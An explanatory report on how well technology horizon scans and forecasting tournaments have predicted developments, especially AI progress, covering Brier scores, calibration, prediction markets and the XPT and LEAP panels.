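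The experts surveyed were better at predicting what people would want than which technology would provide it. In 1971, they correctly foresaw a worldwide computer network for booking transport and hotels, but expected it too early, by 1980. In 1992, they expected nearly every country to have joined an international ISDN network, a digital form of the telephone system, by 2004, but the internet filled that role instead. The panels attributed around 30% of the failed topics from the 1987 and 1992 surveys to a rival technology.

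Yokoo acknowledges that the surveys may have left out important technologies. The checks start from topics that were in the surveys, so they can't measure recall, the share of important technologies that the surveys included.

### Did the lists include generative AI before ChatGPT?

Generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other material on request, is a large development and a useful test of recall. OpenAI brought it to a mass audience by releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but there had been strong signals for at least two years. In 2020, OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, a language model that could write passable articles. A good technology list from 2021 or early 2022 could have included generative AI.

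The IEEE Computer Society's lists of technology predictions did not hold up. Its 12 predictions for 2020 included AI on local devices, attacks on machine learning and thinking skills for robots, but not generative AI. For 2021, the entry closest to generative AI in EEDesignIt's summary was artificial data for training other AI systems. The January 2022 list had 16 trends, several of them about AI. It left out generative AI but included NFTs and the metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds.

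The society released its scorecard for 2022 on 8 December, eight days after ChatGPT appeared. The committee graded only the 16 trends it had listed, so leaving out generative AI did not lower its B/C grade. A year later, it rated generative AI as the most advanced technology on its list and the only one with broad adoption. It also said that generative AI's unusually high growth was one of the biggest differences from its predictions. HPCwire's *IEEE Computer Society Leaders Reveal Predictions on the Technologies to Watch* reported that generative AI applications were among the top two technologies for 2024, but they were already widely known by then.

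The committee could reasonably defend leaving generative AI off its January 2022 list, because its predictions cover a single year and most people who took up generative AI did so after 2022. But the list included other technologies that were still prototypes, including the metaverse, so immaturity did not rule a technology out.

The Japanese survey of 2019 did somewhat better. It covered 702 topics and drew on about 5,300 experts, according to *第11回科学技術予測調査 ST Foresight 2019 の概要* (2019), a summary by NISTEP, the science ministry's policy institute. Two NISTEP researchers, Kishimoto and Tomizawa, later searched all the surveys for topics that mention AI and found 29 in the 2019 survey (*生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, 2025).

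Two of those topics were drafting legal documents, with an importance score of 72, and taking over secretarial work, with 73. People now use generative AI for both. Both ranked near the middle of the AI topics, well below robots to relieve the shortage of farm workers, which came first with 89. The survey deserves partial credit for naming some of the uses, but it treated them as separate inventions. Someone planning from it in 2019 would have expected a legal product and a secretarial product, not one system that could do both and also write computer code.

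The search would miss a topic about, say, automatic writing that did not use the word "AI" or its Japanese equivalent, but this is unlikely to explain the pattern across earlier surveys. Thirteen topics mentioned AI in 1987, none did in 2010, and six did in 2015. The 2010 survey came only two years before deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, won a famous image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Kishimoto and Tomizawa point out that the counts follow the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010, with a delay because organisers choose the topics years before publication. This suggests that the panels wrote about AI when it was already popular and dropped it when it went out of fashion, although a scan is meant to identify developments before they become popular.

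Two series are too few to judge how well scanning did as a whole. A fair assessment would need dozens of lists from the same years, including those of commercial analysts, and a rule for partial credit written before anyone looked at the lists.

### When a warning prevents what it predicts

Defenders of scanning object that some apparent false alarms were warnings that led people to prevent the danger, as may have happened with fishing in the central Arctic. This objection applies only to dangers that somebody had a reason to prevent, so it makes little difference to most technology rankings. A committee's prediction of success did not cause NFTs to lose their appeal, and nobody held back delivery drones because engineers had predicted they would succeed.

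Warnings that prevent the developments they predict could matter more for the conservation scan, where three of the 15 topics had not emerged by 2019. At most, warnings prevented all three, and counting them as hits would raise strict precision from 33% to 53% and loose precision from 73% to 93%.

Anyone who claims such a success should be able to show that the danger was growing, that a particular group took a decision that stopped it, and that the group knew about the warning. It would help to compare places that acted with places that did not. Organisers could make this much easier by recording, when they publish an issue, which indicator should rise if nobody acts and which decisions would count as prevention. (Whether officials read scans and act on them at all is a separate question.)

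Predictions can also help bring about what they predict, which makes them look more accurate than they would otherwise. NISTEP explains that the Japanese surveys exist partly to inform the government's science plans. If experts call a topic important and the government then funds research on it, the topic is more likely to come true. The conservation review has a smaller version of this problem, because scientists who read about a topic in the scan may then write about it, and their articles count as evidence that the topic was growing. Reviewers could at least check how much this matters by repeating the count without the articles that cite the scan.

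## How do forecasting tournaments produce calibrated probabilities?

Old scans are hard to check because the panels rarely wrote down what would count as success. The organisers of a forecasting tournament write this down before anyone gives a probability. They then collect forecasts, let people update them, combine them, wait for the outcome and score everyone. Regular scores show forecasters when they have been overconfident, which members of a scanning panel seldom learn, though no single step makes the probabilities calibrated.

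### From question to score

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, cites a 1983 forecast that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a "significant number" of farms by 2000, a claim too vague to judge. To avoid such vagueness, tournament organisers give every question a date and resolution criteria. Metaculus asks, for example, what the highest score of any AI model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index will be on 31 December 2026. The question writer must decide in advance what happens if the firm behind the index changes its tests or stops publishing. Question writers may also come to favour whatever is easy to measure.

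Each forecaster gives one probability for a yes-or-no question, or spreads their probability over a range if the answer is a number. For example, Metaculus forecasters predicting how many executions the United States would carry out in 2026 at one point gave a 41% chance to exactly 41 executions, about 25% to exactly 40 and about 25% to more than 41. Many organisers, like those who run Delphi exercises, also ask for written reasons so that people can correct one another's factual errors.

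Forecasters can change their probabilities as news arrives. Organisers often score the forecast that stood on each day and average the results, so a person who was right in March does better than one who waited until June. On the resolution date, the organisers apply the rules, record the answer and publish the scores. Some forecasters are AI agents. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest in August 2026.

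### The tournament that produced superforecasters

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces the idea to the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. They could not all be right, and no one could tell from their credentials who was, so scoring their forecasts was a way to find out.

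The largest test began in 2011, when IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a tournament on world events. According to the podcast episode *Predicting the Future Is Possible. ‘Superforecasters’ Know How* (2021), Tetlock recruited and trained a team of ordinary citizens to compete. Thousands of volunteers in his team, the Good Judgment Project, forecast hundreds of events over several years.

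After the first year, the researchers took the most accurate 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them into teams of their own. If they had mostly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the next year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a follow-up study in which the superforecasters stayed accurate for several years. Having better teammates may explain some of that.

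The researchers also tested ways to improve everyone else's forecasts, and found that training and teamwork both made them more accurate. A short training course taught people to begin with a reference class, meaning how often similar events had happened, and to average their estimates when they had several. In The Penn Gazette's *getting it righter*, the project's co-leader Barbara Mellers compares the effect of teamwork to "a steroid injection". Overall, the volunteers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points, mainly in their most confident forecasts.

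The popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by about 30% is much less secure. It comes from a leak reported by the columnist David Ignatius, and much of the underlying data is classified. Analysts also tend to be specialists, and outsiders don't know how many were answering questions in their own field. If an expert on the Horn of Africa misjudges the price of the rouble, that is little evidence about the value of expertise. The public results support a narrower conclusion, that some people forecast better than others and that organisers can identify them by scoring their forecasts.

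### The Brier score

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some organisers also add the squared gap for "no", which doubles every score, so readers should check which version they are looking at.)

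Suppose three of ten events happen. Anna forecasts 30% for every event. The squared gap between her forecast and the outcome is 0.49 for each event that happens and 0.09 for each that doesn't, so she scores (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Ben forecasts 60% for five events, three of which happen, and 0% for the other five, none of which do. He scores (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.12.

Both are perfectly calibrated. Events Anna gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, events Ben gives 60% happen 60% of the time, and events he gives 0% never happen. But only Ben can tell likely events from unlikely ones, an ability called discrimination (or resolution, which is unrelated to a question "resolving"). Anna could have achieved her calibration by knowing only the overall rate.

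The score can be split to show this:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To find the calibration error, group the forecasts by stated probability, take the squared gap between that probability and how often the events in the group happened, and average over all the forecasts. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's rate and the overall rate. Uncertainty is the overall rate multiplied by one minus itself, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. A third forecaster, Carla, picks out the same five events as Ben but is less well calibrated:

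| Forecaster | Probabilities | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% for five, 0% for five | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Carla | 80% for Ben's first five, 20% for the rest | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Carla's probabilities are all 20 points too high, yet she beats Anna. Her mistake is also easier to fix, because anyone who knows her record can subtract 20 points, while no adjustment would make Anna's forecasts informative.

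Real forecasters make Carla's mistake. *Predicting replicability* pools four projects in which researchers, mainly social scientists, predicted whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. Prediction markets were right about 75 of 103 findings, and surveys were right about 68. Both methods clearly distinguished strong findings from weak ones, but their probabilities were on average about ten points too high.

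### Why honesty pays

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper. If someone believes that an event has probability q but reports p, their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right-hand side doesn't depend on the report. The second is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart, whether through exaggeration or excess caution. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 90%, and 0.30 if they report 100%.

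Squaring the gap between probability and outcome is essential because scoring the plain gap would reward forecasters for claiming certainty they didn't have. Under the plain gap, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 by saying 70% but only 0.30 by saying 100%.

A proper scoring rule can still fail to encourage honest forecasts in a contest where only the winner gets a prize. A forecaster in tenth place has little to lose from a few extreme forecasts that might move them into first place. Organisers can reduce this temptation by paying for accuracy over many questions instead of for rank.

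### Combining the forecasts

The average of several forecasts never has a larger squared error than the forecasters' mean squared error, and its error is smaller whenever they disagree. If three forecasters give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens, their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, with a mean of about 0.117. Their average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The difference always equals the variance of the forecasts, which is about 0.027 here.

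The forecaster who said 90% beat the average, but nobody knew beforehand who that would be, and it may be someone else on the next question. Over many questions, the average usually beats most of the individual forecasters, though a very good one may stay ahead of it. Averaging doesn't correct an error that everyone shares.

A median limits the effect of extreme answers. If five people say 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 90%, the mean is 20.8% and the median is 4%. The median helps if the fifth person misread the question, but if that person was the only one who had read the relevant paper, it discards the best forecast, as when Japan's Delphi surveys missed the cloning of livestock.

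Unlike a single Delphi study, a tournament gives organisers a record of each forecaster's past performance, which they can use when combining forecasts. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* describes methods that give more weight to better forecasters and more recent forecasts, and that correct biases the organisers have detected.

One such correction, "extremising", moves the combined probability away from 50%. It makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each learns a separate fact that takes them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both facts should be at about 84%, because each fact multiplies the odds by 7/3. If both had learned the same fact, 70% would be right and extremising would make the forecast overconfident. Organisers have to estimate from past questions how much their forecasters' evidence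 overlaps.

### A million questions

In 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Shachar and Gilead of Tel Aviv University published the largest check of such probabilities, in the journal *PNAS*. They examined resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The first three are prediction markets, where people typically trade a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) gives the exact total as 1,014,122 forecasts over ten years.

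According to the abstract reprinted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. This held on all the platforms and in many of the 12 domains, over periods from hours to years. NEWSru.co.il adds that calibration was already good a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Accuracy kept improving after that, mainly because forecasters got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

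The remaining errors were in areas that matter to governments. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. A planner who sees 30% on a technology contract should probably assume a slightly lower chance. AI may be an exception, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave far too low a probability to the progress AI made on four benchmarks.

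Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out when forecasts from different domains are pooled. Suppose 100 technology contracts and 100 election contracts all trade at 30 cents. If 20 of the technology events and 40 of the election events happen, the overall rate is 30%, even though both sets of prices were off by ten percentage points. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares Kalshi and Polymarket, makes the same argument for examining domains separately.

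The million forecasts are also not all independent, because one outcome can settle several of them. The Metaculus question on executions has five possible answers, and a market might list each as a separate contract even though one number settles them all. An election can settle hundreds of contracts. This doesn't bias the result, but it provides less evidence than a million independent forecasts would, especially for rare events and long periods.

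Decker (2026) argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, disagreeing with Tabarrok's comment on the calibration result, "Can't beat that". A market that gave every sports team a 50% chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated and useless, like Anna's forecasts. A market that named the winner with certainty and was wrong in 1% of games would be slightly miscalibrated but far more valuable. Decker therefore compared Brier scores and found that prediction markets consistently beat every alternative forecast except those of other betting markets on sport. On armed conflict, they beat a specialist model from Uppsala University.

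Decker also tested whether more money makes a market more accurate. Popular markets differ from obscure ones in many ways besides money, so he relied on the fact that traders tend to reinvest their winnings in the kinds of market they already trade in. The added money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run. He notes that the prospect of a bigger market may still lead people to build better forecasting methods.

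The Tel Aviv team's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future "may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is more cautious and says only that the platforms gave informative estimates in aggregate, but no certainty about individual events. This narrower claim is better supported, because people choose questions for these platforms that someone will be able to settle.

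### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of Tetlock's collaborators work, has adapted the tournament format to forecasting AI. It launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people every month for three years. Murphy and colleagues chose 339 experts of the kind that policymakers would consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also answer, for comparison.

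The experts joined because of their positions and the superforecasters because of their forecasting records. As questions resolve, the institute can see which group was more accurate and whether people who expect fast progress forecast better than those who expect slow progress. A one-off panel such as the IEEE's can't make these comparisons. However, many of the first questions concern 2030 or 2040, so much of the scoring is years away.

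For quantities, respondents usually give three figures, their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The median expert gave a 50th percentile of 18% and a 25th percentile of 9% for the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The lower figure means a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. Murphy and colleagues used the three figures to separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. Across questions of this type, each accounted for about half of the variation.

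Respondents also explain their answers, and the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Some questions are open-ended. For example, the organisers asked what cognitive limitations AI has, then turned the most common replies into a forecasting question for a later survey.

The first version of the report misstated one result. The organisers had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Because no official statistic could settle which had come true, they asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP's own panellists would choose each scenario as the closest match in December 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

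A reader pointed out on an internet forum that a share of votes isn't a probability. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will vote "rapid" and 77% "slow", and so answer 23% while seeing no chance of "rapid" winning. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone will vote "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, and also answer 23% by averaging the two cases. The published number could have come from either belief, or from many others. After another blogger took up the criticism, the institute reworded the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

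The same reader had already objected that the scenarios were bundles of achievements, from prize-worthy novels to new cancer cures. A panellist who votes "rapid" in 2030 will mean only that, of the three scenarios, that one is closest to what happened, so the 23% is an even weaker guide to whether all of those achievements will happen.

The question on work hours had a smaller problem with its framing. The organisers told respondents that generative AI was assisting about 2% of US work hours, a figure from an early version of another study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. Experts might well have forecast more than 18% if they had started from 4.1%.

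## How accurate have tournaments been about AI?

Tournament forecasters have usually expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The best-known evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

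### Four surprises

The XPT had 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. Three of those concerned AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). A fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

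| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the squared error is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 for the experts. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and the worst possible score is 1.

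One bad score doesn't prove bad calibration, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. But *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the next Olympiad, so AI's earlier gold-standard result was not just a narrow pass in a lucky year.

### The other resolved questions

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four AI questions, but they had no lead across the full set of 38. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

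The experts' AI forecasts may have been better partly because of optimism, which IEEE's engineers also admitted to, and not only because of their knowledge of AI. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

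Both groups were far more accurate than a comparison sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was also about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which would put it at about the 84th percentile if the scores followed a bell curve.

However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast did not beat the trend rule either. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but the evidence is weak.

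The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have done very badly on AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly. So a planner should still use forecasters, but should draw the trend line first and ask them to explain any departure from it.

### Todd's check of 18 months of forecasts

Newer forecasts show a similar pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' expectations with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. He drew the expectations from his March 2025 article, his own entries as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the forecasts of other LEAP groups, a survey of AI researchers, and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

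| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
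| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

(Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12.)

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. His own FrontierMath forecast was higher than most of the panel's but still far too low, and he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

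This check is useful but rough. Todd chose which forecasts to include, and the groups did not all answer the same questions, so his ranking of the groups is a judgement. Some of his own figures were casual remarks in an article. A forecast can also look worse than it was because the test changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so the 94% is a score on a corrected test. Some of the rise may come from better answer keys, but AI had already passed Todd's 32% six months before the correction.

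A different selection of forecasts gives nearly the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the most prominent public predictions. Five had settled by September, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code. *2025 in AI predictions* also marks as false a forecast, made with 60% confidence, that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025.

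These results conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different people and grade predictions differently. People who make bold predictions in public aren't representative of forecasters, and the median panel member is much more cautious. If a leader predicts something for December and it arrives the following June, it counts as a miss in the Ledger, whereas Todd would call the leader a little too optimistic. Todd's grading is probably more useful to a planner who has to be ready in time.

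### What LEAP's questions have shown so far

LEAP began in 2025, so only a few of its questions provide evidence of its accuracy. One concerned LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, and AI reached the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early.

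A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% meant about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. The forecast was still too low, but the jump in the percentage exaggerates how much AI had improved in a few weeks.

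The panel also expected slower growth in METR's time horizon for AI models than has occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's forecast and slightly below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

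Todd adds that most forecasters expected AI to assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure turned out to be 5.7%. If this was the LEAP question on work hours, the low starting figure the organisers gave may partly explain the underestimate.

Panellists have since raised their expectations. In the same April survey, the institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. For example, their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

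It is less clear whether forecasters have learned to anticipate change or are only following it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises this doubt about surveys of AI researchers. Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental work a person can, moved from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in a 2023 survey. That could be a response to evidence, or it could continue an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. LEAP's latest medians, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are 24 and 21 years away. (They assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.)

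### A group that was often close

The best counter-evidence is a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives these results:

| Measure | Near the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
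| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

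The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, which is respectable calibration, but for revenue only 58% did.

These people were not typical forecasters. AI Digest found them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their forecasts show that people could foresee how fast AI would improve on benchmarks in 2025, but a reader would have had to know in advance to trust this group over the superforecasters.

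Even they missed badly on revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an August 2024 figure as the starting point, though revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by December. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, so a better starting point would have closed only about a fifth of the gap. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too low on revenue, which she forecast at about $17 billion.

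They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many doubted that models could give non-experts much help. That error matters more for safety planning than being off by a few points on a coding test.

### Why were so many forecasts too slow?

Superforecasters learn to start with a reference class, and the record for most technologies justifies caution. Prediction platforms have tended to overestimate the chances of technology events, and XPT participants were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. A forecaster who applied the same caution to every technology would have done well in those fields but underestimated AI progress, and it is hard to know beforehand which technology will be the exception.

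Good forecasters also give a lot of weight to slow change. The superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions about world events, where things often stay as they are. They were similarly cautious in the XPT about spending on the largest AI training runs. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, they expected growth of 6.4% to 11% a year, while the research group Epoch assumed 34% to 91%. Spending would take 7 to 11 years to double at the superforecasters' rates, compared with one to two and a half years at Epoch's. Some XPT teams argued that companies were cutting costs and that the recent growth could not last, which were sensible arguments in 2022. The experts were nearly as cautious as the superforecasters, with a range of 5.7% to 19.5%.

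The problem is worse when there is little past data. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would continue or fade, so he often forecast a point halfway between the two outcomes. The faster trend continued. FrontierMath was about a month old when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made in the AI Digest survey before the announcement were too low, and those made after it were slightly too high. The median forecast from fifteen people on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 66%, far above the 40.7% that Epoch AI recorded.

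Todd also blames his failure to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% after another 18 months, while doubling every six months gives 32%. Doubling must stop before 100%, but a forecaster who adds points will underestimate the score for most of its rise.

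Taking the median does not remove these errors, because forecasters share many of them. They read the same news and look at the same charts, and a shared belief about how fast AI is advancing affects their answers to every AI question. If that belief is wrong, their forecasts for mathematics, coding and revenue will all miss in the same direction, and adding similar forecasters will not help.

### Is this only a small sample?

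How strongly the XPT's four AI results count against the superforecasters depends on how closely related the four outcomes were. If they were independent, the superforecasters' own probabilities would make the chance of all four 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, which would be overwhelming evidence of a mistake. But if a single cause, such as an unexpected jump in the quality of language models, settled all of them, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43, and a competent group could be that unlucky.

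The same error has recurred, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in 2021 in which professional forecasters predicted progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and progress was faster than they expected. They underestimated it again in his follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts' forecasts were even lower. Forecasters therefore had a warning but did not adjust enough. However, these contests are not fully independent of the XPT, because they used two of the same benchmarks during the same surge in AI.

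A better sample would have many AI questions, chosen before anyone knew the answers, on subjects that do not all rise together. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed an earlier sample that came closer, the 111 AI questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Of these, 69 had clear answers by June 2023.

There is enough evidence to say that general-purpose forecasters have underestimated how fast AI capabilities and revenue would grow since 2021, but not enough to say how to correct their forecasts. Doubling every median in the AI Digest survey, for example, would have produced a revenue forecast close to the actual figure, but it would also have predicted a FrontierMath score of 80%, twice the real one, and an even larger public outcry, which never came.

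### Do accurate forecasters hold different views on long-run risk?

The XPT's organisers hoped to use participants' accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose forecasts of long-term risks to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the less accurate ones. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

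The AI Digest survey produced a similar result over one year. People who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected this later. Epoch AI notes that someone may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores are weak evidence of how soon AI will replace human workers.

The XPT could have missed a real link between participants' accuracy and their estimates of AI risk. The scores rest on 38 questions, many of them easy, and participants differed little in accuracy, so luck accounts for a good part of each person's score. Until there is better evidence, the XPT's accuracy results are not a reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk to the experts', or the reverse.

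More of its questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

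## How do scans and tournaments compare, and can they be combined?

Scans and tournaments fail in different ways. A scanning panel can identify the right development without making any checkable claims about it, while tournament forecasters can be well calibrated on questions that miss what matters. Several groups have therefore tried to combine the two methods, usually by turning broad issues or scenarios into narrow questions for forecasters.

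| | Horizon scan | Forecasting tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A shortlist of issues, each described in a few sentences | Probabilities for precisely worded questions |
| Time span | Often five to ten years | Mostly months to a few years |
| Cost | About 25 people, part-time, for several months | Often hundreds of forecasters, plus question writers, sometimes for years |
| Novelty | A reason to list an issue | Irrelevant to the score, and someone must think of the question first |
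| Accountability | Occasional reviews years later, often by the organisers | A score for every forecaster once the questions resolve |
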